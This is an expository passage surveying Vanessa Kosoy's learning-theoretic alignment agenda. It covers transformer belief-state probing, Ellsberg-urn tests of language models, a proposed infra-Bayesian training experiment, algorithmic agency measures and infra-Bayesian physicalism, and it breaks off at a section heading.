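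Part of the remark can be made precise enough to test. Suppose a Bayesian predictor gives a source with an $\ell$-bit description a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$. Its total log loss (the standard penalty for assigning a low probability to what happens) is then at most $\ell$ bits more than that of a predictor that knows the source, however long the data run. If training a network amounts to learning with such a prior, the network's total excess loss should grow roughly with the length of the source's description, in some language that is the same for all sources. The main difficulty in testing this would be finding that language.

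Good prediction wouldn't be enough for Kosoy, because her prior must also allow efficient planning. Her remark also doesn't depend on infra-Bayesianism. The hypotheses in a frugal prior could be single distributions or sets of them, so a network with ordinary Bayesian beliefs might confirm it. To support infra-Bayesianism, researchers would need to find that a network's activations encode a range of probabilities for the same event, and that its choices follow the worst case in that range.

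### Belief states inside transformers

The closest measurements use hidden Markov models, which emit symbols while moving between states that an observer can't see. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the observer gives a probability of 2/3 to the random bit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. If the second symbol is also 1, it must be the random bit, so the symbol after it will be 0.

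In general, the observer's belief is a list of probabilities η, one for each hidden state. After symbol *x* it becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where the matrix $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of each move between states that emits *x*, and the denominator makes the new list sum to one. This is Bayes' rule for a moving target.

A belief about three hidden states is a point in a triangle. For a source called Mess3, the points an observer can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict Mess3's next symbol without showing it the hidden states. They then recorded the 64 numbers in its final residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. A linear probe, which is a linear regression from those numbers to the correct belief, recovered the fractal. The probe worked on inputs left out of the fitting, and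 the shape emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point.

A network could pass that test by encoding only its forecast for the next symbol, since in Mess3 the forecast determines the belief. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second source, which emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. An observer could hold 36 different beliefs about it, many of which give the same forecast. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect) and distances between forecasts poorly (0.31). The network had kept information that doesn't help predict the next symbol but helps predict later ones. The researchers found this information when they combined all the layers, but not in the last layer alone.

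Two papers from 2025 extended the finding. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* describes how attention, the transformer's mechanism for combining information from earlier symbols, builds up these beliefs. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* applies similar probes to several types of network.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight language models rather than toy networks. They prompted the language models with 20,000 symbols from each of 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 symbols and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the encoded belief with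 a different one, the language model's predictions changed to match.

This is the result closest to Kosoy's remark, because the models learned unfamiliar sources from the prompt alone and so must have started with some kind of prior over sources. But Balcells and colleagues chose sources that the models could predict well, so the result doesn't show how broad that prior is. The models also learned imperfectly. Predictions by Qwen3.5-9B, the main model studied, were typically about as accurate as those of a method that remembers only the last three to five symbols.

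A frugal prior also has to describe a world by its parts, and some evidence suggests that networks can do this. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint behaviour of small automata that respond to each other's symbols. If two automata have three states each and one of them has three possible actions, a belief about the whole system takes 26 numbers, while separate beliefs about the parts take ten. The transformers represented these beliefs separately, and probes recovered them with an R² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one automaton closed about 98% of the gap between the original predictions and the correct new ones, though this didn't work for every system tested.

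The saving grows quickly with the number of parts. Twenty independent objects with ten states each need 180 numbers instead of 10²⁰. But Ehrlich and colleagues found that blurring the observed behaviour can destroy the separation and force the network to use more dimensions. Infra-Bayesian designers who merge a model's detailed states to simplify it could therefore end up with a more complex one. The experiment didn't raise the problem of Alice and Bob trying to simulate each other, because the agents were fixed automata, simple enough for the network to model fully.

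Successful probes can also be misleading. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sources with four hidden states, and probes on their activations recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of up to 0.925. But a probe on an untrained network with random weights did about as well, and a probe that used only the last four symbols did as well or better. The information was already in the input, so finding it in the activations didn't show that the network had learned anything. This objection is weaker against experiments that change the encoded belief and observe the predicted change in behaviour.

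As far as they go, these experiments support the view that trained networks hold ordinary Bayesian beliefs. They can't count against infra-Bayesian beliefs, because every source had definite probabilities, and in that case the two theories agree.

No published work seems to report credal sets inside networks trained in the ordinary way. Recent language-model research uses credal sets as a deliberate design feature. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses them to decide when a model should commit to an answer, and *XU-RS* (2026) tries to explain how wide the sets are in models built to produce them.

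A probe alone couldn't show whether a network holds infra-Bayesian beliefs. A network with ordinary Bayesian beliefs that is unsure of a coin's bias might encode an average and a spread around it, and a probe could calculate the ends of an interval from those. Experimenters would also need to test whether the network's choices depend on the ends or on the average.

### How language models bet on unknown urns

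One of Ellsberg's puzzles tests choices directly, using two urns of red and black balls. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the other has 100 balls in an unknown proportion. Most people prefer to bet on the urn with the known proportion, whether they are betting on red or black. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, adapted those two questions for language models and collected 100 responses from each of four large models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. All 400 responses followed the human pattern. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and no one seems to have published comparable results for the frontier models of late 2026.

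*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) offered smaller open models a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Drawing red won the same prize from either urn, and the researchers varied the size of the prize. Most of the models chose the known urn almost every time, showing a much stronger aversion to the unknown mix than people usually do. A version of Olmo3-7B seemed to be an exception, but its choices mostly followed the order of the options.

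Tak and colleagues found, however, that models that reason before answering come close to maximising expected value when the odds are known. Ge et al. (2026) compared 20 models on risky choices and also found reasoning models closer to that standard than conversational ones. Infra-Bayesianism recommends maximising expected value when the odds are known and being cautious when they are unknown, but a model could also pick up this combination from people's answers or from the many textbooks that discuss Ellsberg. Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences in general, and they suspect that training on human feedback is partly responsible.

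Bayesian reasoning could also explain the choices in these bets. Tak and colleagues used a version in which only red wins, so a model that suspects the unknown urn contains mostly black balls will avoid it without any worst-case reasoning. Bini and colleagues asked about both colours, which rules out that explanation. But a Bayesian who thinks red and black are equally likely in the unknown urn is indifferent between the urns for either colour, and so loses nothing by picking the known urn both times.

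Raising the unknown urn's prize slightly, from 1 to 1.1, would settle this. Let *r* be a Bayesian's probability of drawing red from that urn. The Bayesian prefers the known urn for red only if 1.1*r* is below 0.5, so *r* must be below about 0.45. Preferring it for black requires 1.1(1 − *r*) to be below 0.5, so *r* must be above about 0.55. No value of *r* satisfies both conditions. An infra-Bayesian agent that knows nothing about the unknown urn would prefer the known one in both cases, however large the unknown urn's prize was.

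### The least favourable prior

The difficulty with single bets is general. Let *C* be a credal set and π a policy with expected payoff $u(\mu,\pi)$ under distribution μ. If *C* is closed and convex, the actions and outcomes are finite in number, and the agent may randomise, then von Neumann's minimax theorem and its later extensions give

$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \in C} u(\mu,\pi) \;=\; \min_{\mu \in C} \max_\pi u(\mu,\pi).$$

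Let *v* be this common value, π\* a policy that achieves the maximum on the left, and μ\* a distribution that achieves the minimum on the right. The policy π\* earns *v* in its worst case, so it earns at least *v* under μ\*. No policy earns more than *v* under μ\*, so the cautious policy π\* is also a best policy for an ordinary Bayesian who is certain of μ\*. Statisticians call μ\* the least favourable prior.

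One decision, however cautious, can't show that an agent is infra-Bayesian. An observer has to change the payoffs and check whether the beliefs implied by the agent's choices change too. A Bayesian's prior stays the same when the payoffs change, whereas the least favourable prior implied by an infra-Bayesian's choices usually changes with them.

A worst-case agent's preference between the urns also depends on whether it treats its bets as separate. Suppose it collects the winnings from both of Ellsberg's bets. Betting on red and then on black from the unknown urn has an expected total of *r* + (1 − *r*) = 1, whatever the chance *r* of drawing red. The known urn offers the same total, so an agent that considers the bets together has no reason to avoid the unknown urn. Bini and colleagues put both questions in one prompt and told the models to treat them as completely separate, so their result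 depends on the models following that instruction.

Helzner's *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) measures how strongly an agent's choices respond to expected utility, and tries the method on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with bets that include Ellsberg-style urns. At realistic sample sizes, choices under uncertainty reveal little about an agent's beliefs and utilities, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. Helzner says that the model can't test for ambiguity aversion because it assumes expected utility. A maximin version would be hard to fit, because the minimum over a set of priors has sharp corners, which the usual gradient-based software handles poorly. Smoothing the corners adds a parameter that is easily confused with the agent's sensitivity.

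*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) analyses a richer test from economics, in which people spread a budget over three assets that each pay out in a different state of the world. One state has a known probability of 1/3, and the other two share the remaining 2/3 in an unknown way. A risk-averse Bayesian who thinks the two unknown states equally likely buys equal amounts of their assets only if the prices are equal. A risk-averse maximin agent that allows each of those states a probability from 1/6 to 1/2 buys equal amounts at any price ratio from 1/3 to 3, because if the holdings were unequal, Murphy would make the state that pays less more likely. A few dozen budgets at different prices would distinguish the two agents, and a language model could go through them in minutes.

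Coin tosses offer another test, because an infra-Bayesian agent can hedge by tossing a coin to choose its colour, whereas a Bayesian never gains by randomising. *Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) points out that the usual link between ambiguity aversion and randomising concerns a coin tossed after nature has settled the state, and develops a model of people who dislike tossing the coin beforehand. For an infra-Bayesian agent, a coin tossed beforehand is also a hedge, because Murphy knows the policy but not how the coin lands. The timing of the toss can therefore help distinguish infra-Bayesianism from other theories of ambiguity aversion.

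The most distinctive test would use the infra-Bayesian update and check whether an agent's choice after observing "not yellow" depends on what yellow would have paid.

### Which kinds of training reward worst-case choices

Training on text prediction rewards a network for averaging probabilities across cases it can't tell apart. Suppose a phrase appears equally often in two kinds of document, and the next word is "yes" 10% of the time in one and 40% of the time in the other. If the context doesn't reveal the kind of document, the network has to give one forecast for both.

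| Forecast for "yes" | Average log loss | Log loss in the worse kind of document |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| 40% | 0.61 | 0.67 |

A forecaster guarding against the worst case would say 40%. Training lowers the average loss, so it pushes the network towards 25%, the Bayesian answer. A text predictor is therefore unlikely to hold infra-Bayesian beliefs, and its caution about urns more probably comes from imitating people or from later training.

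Self-play is more promising. When a system learns poker by playing against copies of itself, its opponents learn to exploit any predictable weakness, so training favours strategies with a good worst case. In adversarial training, an attacker alters the inputs to maximise the network's loss, and the network learns to keep that loss low. Both methods reward good worst-case performance, as infra-Bayesianism does. But the minimax theorem applies here too. A network that plays rock, paper and scissors equally often may have learned only that policy, without internally representing the opponents it guards against.

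### A proposed experiment

One possible experiment is to train a small network on a source that is partly predictable and partly controlled by an adversary, then see how the network bets on the part it can't predict. There is no sign that anyone has tried this.

Kosoy's example of a sequence in which every second bit is zero would be a poor test, because a network that learned the zeros would fit either theory. As she acknowledges in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that a version of Solomonoff's method learns to predict a deterministic, computable part of a sequence even when the whole sequence is uncomputable. A test would have to use bets on the remaining bits to tell the theories apart.

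In each episode, the network would read 50 symbols from a hidden Markov model with three states, A, B and C. It would then choose between a sure payment and a bet on one final bit. A winning bet would pay 1. The hidden state would limit the probability that the bit is 1 to a range, without fixing its exact value: 0.4 to 0.6 in state A, 0.2 to 0.8 in B, and 0.7 to 0.9 in C. The training algorithm would use the bit to calculate the reward, but the network would never see it.

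One group of networks would train on bits whose probability is drawn uniformly from the range. For the other group, an adversary that knows the hidden state would choose the probability after seeing the offer and the network's chance of accepting each option. The table gives the value of each bet once the network is sure of the state. The Bayesian here has a fixed belief centred on the midpoint of the range.

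| Bet | Theory | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On 1 | Bayesian | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| On 1 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| On 0 | Bayesian | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| On 0 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Comparing states A and B provides most of the evidence, because their ranges have the same middle but different widths. Against a sure payment of 0.3, the Bayesian bets in both states, while the infra-Bayesian agent bets in A and takes the payment in B. If the options are the two bets and a sure payment of 0.45, the infra-Bayesian agent in B should split its choices evenly between the bets, although it would take the payment if offered only one of them. If a network treats A and B as equally likely, the value it places on a bet on 1 would also show how it combines hypotheses, since that value is 0.3 under a classical mixture and 0.2 under a Knightian union.

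The experiment can distinguish an infra-Bayesian agent from a Bayesian one only if the adversary can react to each offer. If the adversary had to commit first, and the two bets were equally likely to come up with the same sure payments, its most damaging choice in state B would be 0.5. The best reply would then be to value both bets at 0.5, as the Bayesian does, and an infra-Bayesian agent that knew the order of moves would do the same.

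Both theories predict that a probe will find beliefs about the hidden state in the middle layers, but their predictions differ for the layers just before the choice. For a Bayesian agent, A and B lead to identical decisions, so the difference between them can disappear in those layers, as it did from the last layer in the second experiment by Shai and colleagues. For an infra-Bayesian agent, the difference must remain. A stronger test is to replace the encoded belief "surely A" with "surely B" and offer a guaranteed payment of 0.3. The Bayesian agent's choice shouldn't change, while the infra-Bayesian agent should switch from the bet to the payment. X's results show that the experiment needs an untrained copy of the network and a probe that uses only the last few symbols as controls.

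Networks trained on random bits will probably match the Bayesian rows, because their training rewards averaging. If they made worst-case choices instead, that would be surprising, and it would be the best evidence for infra-Bayesianism that this design could produce. Networks trained against the adversary will probably match the infra-Bayesian rows, but that alone would show only that the training worked. Testing them on new kinds of offer would be more informative. For example, a bet that pays 2 if the bit is 1 and 1 if it is 0 has an infra-Bayesian value of 1.2 in state B and a Bayesian value of 1.5. There would be no particular reason to expect 1.2 from a network that had only memorised good replies to familiar offers.

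A network that got it right could still be a more complicated kind of Bayesian, one that expects a hostile opponent to react to every offer. Its choices can't rule this out, and Kosoy notes that infra-Bayesianism can be rewritten as a zero-sum game against Murphy with ordinary expected utility. But for anyone trying to build these agents, this distinction matters less than whether the network can do the calculation. If ordinary training can produce an approximation that takes little compute to what Aryal and colleagues programmed explicitly, and it also works on new bets, larger infra-Bayesian experiments become much more practical.

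## Measures of agency and physicalist hypotheses that no one can yet compute

The experiment with the adversary assumes which system is the agent and what it is rewarded for. The agenda's own alignment proposal can't assume this, because it calls for an AI that works out from scratch which parts of the universe are agents, which of them is its user, and what that user wants.

Kosoy told Petillo that she uses "agent" to mean a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is embedded in, and uses them to make long-term plans. She wants the definition to cover humans, partly because an AI might use the theory to learn people's values. Formalizing this idea has produced some of the agenda's most ambitious definitions, but no one seems to have computed any of them for a real system.

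### Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring a policy π by its average performance over all computable environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi,\mu).$$

The weights are those of AIXI's prior, where $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of environment $\mu$, is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. As before, $V(\pi,\mu)$ is the policy's expected total reward, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, so the measure shows how close any other policy comes to AIXI. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* names two weaknesses of this measure.

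The first is that program length depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine. Switching machines changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, which theorists can usually ignore. Here the constant appears in an exponent, so it can change scores greatly. Suppose one environment rewards only button A and another only button B, and that on one machine their shortest programs are 1 and 101 bits long. Pressing A forever then scores at least 0.5. On a machine where the two lengths are swapped, the environment that rewards A adds only $2^{-101}$ to the score, and pressing B forever counts as more intelligent. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable policy, one can choose a machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

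The measure's other weakness is that the agent receives reward through one of its observation channels. A highly intelligent agent that cares about malaria and ignores its reward signal would score poorly. The measure therefore can't help discover what an unfamiliar system is trying to do.

### The agenda's own measure

Kosoy's replacement, the algorithmic descriptive agency measure, looks for the goal and the beliefs that make the best sense of a policy:

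$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\Bigl(\;\min_{\pi':\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\zeta_M}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\zeta_M}[U]} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U,M)\Bigr).$$

$U$ is a candidate utility function, which gives every complete history of actions and observations a value between 0 and 1. $M$ is a universal machine, and $\zeta_M$ is the Solomonoff prior it defines, so choosing $M$ means choosing the agent's initial beliefs. The minimum is the length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as π on $U$. The formula subtracts the length of a joint description of $U$ and $M$ from this minimum, and uses the pair that makes the difference largest. All lengths are measured relative to one fixed reference machine.

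Suppose a goal and prior together take 500 bits to describe. If the shortest program that pursues that goal as well as π does is 3,000 bits long, this reading of π scores 2,500 bits. If the shortest is 600 bits long, it scores only 100.

The subtraction is Kosoy's answer to the objection that any behaviour is optimal for a goal that rewards exactly that behaviour. Describing such a goal means describing the policy π. If π takes 3,000 bits to describe, so does the goal. Since π itself meets the goal, the difference is about zero.

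This reply works against contrived goals, but it assumes that the system is trying to maximise something. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also covers a person who reliably acts against their own values. Such a person behaves the same as someone with the opposite values, and the formula will always yield those opposite values.

The measure also depends less on the choice of reference machine than Legg and Hutter's does. Changing the machine shifts $g$ by at most a constant, which matters little when scores can be arbitrarily large. AIXI's score is infinite, and a computable policy's score is at most about its length, so Kosoy interprets $g$ as roughly the number of bits in a policy that contribute to its agency.

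Recovering a system's goal is harder. The natural candidates are the utility functions that reach or nearly reach the maximum, but a rock has no canonical goal, so the answer can be stable only for strongly agentic systems. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, the two functions agree locally up to scaling and an added constant. She later noted that this is false as stated, though other versions might hold.

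### Which parts are uncomputable

| Term | Why no one can compute it | Possible stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| $K$, the length of the shortest program | No general method can rule out a shorter one | Code length in a restricted language with a time limit |
| $\zeta_M$, the prior over environments | It includes programs that never halt | A finite set of simulated environments |
| The minimum over policies | There are infinitely many rivals | A search over small automata or networks |
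| The supremum over goals and priors | There are infinitely many of these too | One prior and a fixed family of reward functions |

Missing a short rival policy in one search makes the system look more agentic than it is, while missing a good goal in the other makes it look less agentic. An estimate with both errors is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound.

The formula needs a limit on how long π′ may run, but has none. Without one, π′ can be a short program that contains the goal and the prior and tries every plan by brute force. That program's length is about $K(U,M)$ plus the length of a search routine, and the formula subtracts $K(U,M)$. So any policy that falls noticeably short of perfection scores at most about the length of the search routine, plus a few bits to specify how long to search. If the routine takes 5,000 bits, a mouse, a person and a multinational company all score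 at most about 5,000 bits. Kosoy says that the measure inherits AIXI's problems and will eventually need the complexity measure belonging to a frugal universal prior. Nobody has found that prior, so there is no replacement for $K$ yet.

One variant is closer to something an experimenter could estimate. It replaces the length of the shortest rival with $\log_2(1/p)$, where *p* is the probability that a policy drawn at random from a simplicity prior does at least as well as the system. If the goal is fixed and the prior can be sampled, an experimenter could estimate *p* by drawing policies and counting how many do at least as well. If one in a thousand does, this term is about 10 bits. But the number of draws needed doubles with every bit, so a value of 40 bits needs about a trillion. Kosoy slightly prefers the original formula, and it is an open problem whether the two always agree up to a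 constant.

### Hypotheses about which computations the universe runs

The agency measure applies to a policy that someone has already isolated and whose inputs and outputs are marked. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is the agenda's attempt to do without that marking. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) starts from the problem that AIXI treats its own viewpoint as privileged. An AIXI-like agent needs "bridge rules" that translate the state of the universe into its own camera pixels, and these distort its judgment of which hypotheses are simple. "If every pixel goes black, the laws of physics change" is a short hypothesis about pixels, so the agent takes it fairly seriously, and a towel thrown over the camera could wrongly make it doubt its physics. The same hypothesis is far more complicated when written in terms of particles, because it has to describe the camera.

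The agent also can't count its own existence as evidence for a theory such as evolution, since it treats that existence as given. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022) discusses bridge rules and a more exotic worry, malign priors. A hypothetical agent in another universe might run many simulations of the AI's viewpoint, designed so that the simplest explanation of what the AI sees is that it is in a simulation. That agent could then exploit the AI's belief that it is being simulated.

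A physicalist hypothesis has two parts that may depend on each other: the state of the physical universe and a "computational universe", which assigns a result to every program under consideration. For example, a mistaken computational universe might assign 42 to a program that computes 7 × 9, instead of 63. The agent can be uncertain about both parts, so a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over pairs of physical states and computational universes.

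An operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the universe is running. Roughly, a program is running if a different result would require the physical world to be different. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) applies this to 7 × 9, which is running if a person or a calculator ever works it out, or if anyone ever arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

The simplest case has an exact answer. Suppose the physical world is a single lamp and there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1. According to the hypothesis, the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. These two distributions overlap by 0.2 (lamp on) plus 0.1 (lamp off). The greatest probability that the program isn't running is this overlap, 0.3. In general it is

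$$1 - d_{TV}(\phi_0, \phi_1),$$

where $\phi_0$ and $\phi_1$ are the distributions over physical states for the two outputs, and $d_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in probability they give to any event.

The agent here must leave the results of computations open in a way that a single probability distribution can't, which is a real argument for infra-Bayesianism. An agent certain that 2 + 2 is 4 has no alternative result to compare, and Kosoy says that with purely Bayesian hypotheses the transform implies, more or less, that every program is always running.

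Larger cases quickly become unmanageable. Five programs with yes-or-no outputs give 32 computational universes and about four billion sets of them. The definition also imposes a condition for each of the roughly 10⁴⁸ functions from the set of 32 universes to itself. A clever algorithm might avoid listing them all, but Kosoy and Appel leave the transform's computational complexity for future study. Gergely Szűcs's application of the framework to quantum mechanics is also theoretical.

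### Objections to physicalism

The most serious objection was to a consequence called the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can never consider an outcome worse because more computations run. It arises because the original transform limits how likely it is that a computation isn't running, but never rules out that it is running, since some undiscovered small-scale feature of physics might depend on it. For an agent that cares only about seeing a red room or a green room, seeing both must be at least as good as seeing either, and seeing neither must be the worst outcome. So no world can be worse than nothing, and for a selfish agent death is the worst possible fate. People plainly have preferences that break this rule. Kosoy and Appel suggested, among other things, that humans might not be true physicalists, that the formalism might be wrong, or that one should accept the odd conclusions.

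The 2025 article removes the principle with a "conservative" bridge transform, which keeps the possibilities where as few computations are running as the hypothesis allows and discards most of the rest. The drawback is that making a hypothesis more precise can add a possibility that the vaguer one excluded. For example, in a universe with one possible physical state and a single yes-or-no computation, an agent that knows nothing concludes that the computation isn't running. If it adopts the narrower hypothesis that the answer is yes, it concludes that the computation is running.

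Kosoy and Appel had considered nearly the same repair in 2021 but criticized it because they expected losing this property to damage the agent's ability to learn. The repair fixed the ethical problem, but nobody can yet say whether they were right about learning, because physicalist agents have no regret bounds of either kind. The 2025 article calls the missing link to learning theory the biggest hole in the framework.

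"Running" may also not be an objective property. If a hypothesis includes some mathematical fact, the transform always counts that fact as physically present, which seems to make what counts as running depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is itself part of the universe, so once it has learned the fact, the fact is recorded there. This is plausible for one agent's knowledge of itself, but Kosoy and Appel offer it tentatively and call for more formal work.

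The 2025 article argues that the framework addresses many problems beyond the one it was built for, including rewards for things the agent doesn't observe and evidence drawn from one's own existence. This supports the framework, but less than it would if the problems were unrelated. Most of them come from defining everything in terms of one agent's inputs and outputs, so any theory that dropped this might help with several.

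### From running computations to a user's values

Physicalist superimitation combines the two theories into an alignment proposal. "Superimitation" means pursuing another agent's goals much better than that agent does. The proposal informally specifies what the AI should optimise but gives no algorithm for optimising it. An earlier version was called PreDCA, and Kosoy has since renamed the proposal computational superimitation and its underlying framework formal computational realism.

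The AI has a prior over physicalist hypotheses and first applies the bridge transform to each one to find which computations are running. A real system would need a joint model of physics and computation detailed enough to include a human brain. Researchers already perform a measurable counterpart of this step on artificial networks when they replace an encoded belief and check that the output changes as predicted. But they have to guess which computation to look for, and they change only one copy of it. The bridge transform covers every program and depends on what would differ if the program's result were different everywhere at once.

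Next the AI applies the agency measure to pick out the computations that are agents. This would also settle where a person begins and ends, a question Kosoy has no ready answer to. A person's inputs might be light on the retina or voltages at the edge of the cortex, and an inner monologue might count as both input and output. This step requires a computable agency measure and a threshold. Kosoy warns that if the threshold is wrong, or something else in the room qualifies as an agent, the result could be "the AI version of 'The Fly'", after the film in which a scientist's body is merged with an insect's.

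The AI identifies the user by looking for a tight causal loop. Kosoy imagines it starting up in a room where the user can read everything it outputs and it can watch the user through a camera. No other agent would affect it, and be affected by it, so quickly and directly during its early history. This is the easiest part of the plan to measure, because an engineer could vary the AI's messages at random and record who responds and how fast. But the formal version requires causal relations between computations, not between people and screens. After identifying the user, the AI considers only the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what they want.

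The fourth step is to infer the user's utility function from the program the user's mind runs, including what the user would do in situations that never arise. Nobody has this program for any human. Preference data and inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function from behaviour, are rough substitutes, but they rely on assumptions about how people make mistakes.

*A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* argues that human biases may be so numerous and systematic that even a very capable framework can't separate them from values, and that the consequences could be awful. Kosoy answers that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational and change it when that is worth the effort, which suggests that such behaviour comes from limited computation, limited information or noise.

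The formula for *g* can count a taste as one of a person's values even if that person considers it a weakness. Suppose that adding a taste for sugar to someone's utility function takes 50 extra bits. If much of that person's ingenuity goes into getting sugar, the addition might lengthen the shortest equally good policy by 200 bits, and the measure would then treat the taste as a value. Kosoy's reply covers biases that look like random error, but not those that people act on skilfully.

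Kosoy points out that even a perfect method would presumably infer the goal exactly only for an infinitely agentic user, who would need no help. For anyone else, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of having the AI pursue it more effectively. She therefore wants to give the AI an advantage, preferably faster computation.

Finally, the AI discards hypotheses that contain no user or more than one. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, judging the outcomes under each remaining hypothesis by the utility function of that hypothesis's user. In a refinement, the possible users bargain, and the AI falls back on this policy if they fail to agree. This step needs a physicalist prior that permits planning, and there is nothing to measure until the earlier steps work.

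Kosoy thinks the proposal is worth this trouble because she knows of no other that explains how to keep harmful hypotheses from dominating an AI's beliefs. The explanation rests on an informal conjecture that two physicalist agents with similar priors and mostly shared evidence will end up with similar beliefs. Suppose simulators copy Alice's surroundings to deceive her. If Alice watches Bob closely, the simulation must contain Bob too, and a physicalist Bob will give the simulation hypothesis about as much credence as she does. If Alice is the AI and Bob is its user, the AI won't act on a simulation hypothesis that its user would reject. But a crude copy of Bob might be enough to fool Alice. Humans also may not be physicalist agents, in which case the conjecture doesn't apply to the user.

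### Theories that found an estimator

Singular learning theory began with equally abstract mathematics, and Kosoy has named it as a field with better connections to experiments. Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient λ. Around a trained network with parameters $w^*$, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the network's own shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as ε decreases. With one parameter and a loss of $w^2$, that region has width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, it is flatter near its minimum and λ is 1/4. A lower λ means that fewer bits are needed to specify the network precisely enough to keep its loss within ε.

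In 2023 Edmund Lau and colleagues published an estimator for this local learning coefficient:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{w}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\Bigr),$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on *n* training examples. To get the expectation, they start at the trained network and take noisy gradient steps with a pull back towards the start, then average the loss along the way. Everything in the formula is something engineers already compute. The definition also concerns only the neighbourhood of one network, so nobody has to search a space of programs. And theorists knew the exact answer for deep linear networks, which allowed Lau and colleagues to check the method on networks with up to 100 million parameters. Researchers have since used it to pick out stages in the training of small language models. The estimates still depend on the settings of the sampler.

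The learning coefficient doesn't measure goals, but it could help to replace $K$. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* expects singular learning theory and the agenda to benefit each other, especially where both deal with simplicity. One could train many networks to match a system's performance and use the simplest in place of the shortest program that performs as well. The measure of agency would then also need the goal's complexity in the same units, which the policy network's learning coefficient doesn't provide.

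Other researchers have computed goal-directedness in small grid worlds. Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) used Bayes' rule to compare whether a system's movements are better explained by an agent with a goal or by a device that maps inputs to outputs. Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024) searched a family of utility functions for the one that, combined with some degree of rationality, best predicts the system's choices. The score is the improvement over predicting that the system acts at random. With two actions, a system that always takes the predictably better one scores $\ln 2$ per decision, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

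In both cases the researchers could compute a score because they fixed in advance most of what superimitation is supposed to discover. They knew the environment and the agent's boundary, planning took little compute, and they restricted the possible goals. MacDermott and colleagues avoid contrived goals by choosing which variables a utility function may depend on, whereas Kosoy penalizes description length. Choosing the variables makes the calculation feasible, but someone has to choose them again for each new system.

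Kosoy's measure could have a toy version of this kind. An automaton with three states, a fixed starting state, two observations and two actions has only 46,656 possible policies, and a laptop could score all of them against a list of simple environments and goals. But each policy takes less than 16 bits to specify, while a change of programming language can shift description lengths by hundreds of bits. Such shifts are negligible for very agentic systems, but here they would dominate every score, so the ranking would mostly reflect the choice of language. A system large enough to make the shifts negligible has far too many policies to enumerate, and scoring it requires the frugal language that researchers haven't found.

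## The case for theory before experiments, and when proponents expect experiments

If researchers scored a toy automaton for agency now, the result would depend mostly on which programming language they chose, so theorists have more to do before that experiment is worth running. Kosoy also has a general argument for putting theory first that would apply even where experiments are already feasible. Her premises are that trends measured without a theory can't be trusted once conditions change, that researchers can study algorithms by mathematics alone, that the worst failure can happen only once, and that alignment has too few theorists. She made most of this argument in her interview with Petillo, around the end of 2023.

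### Trends that stop holding

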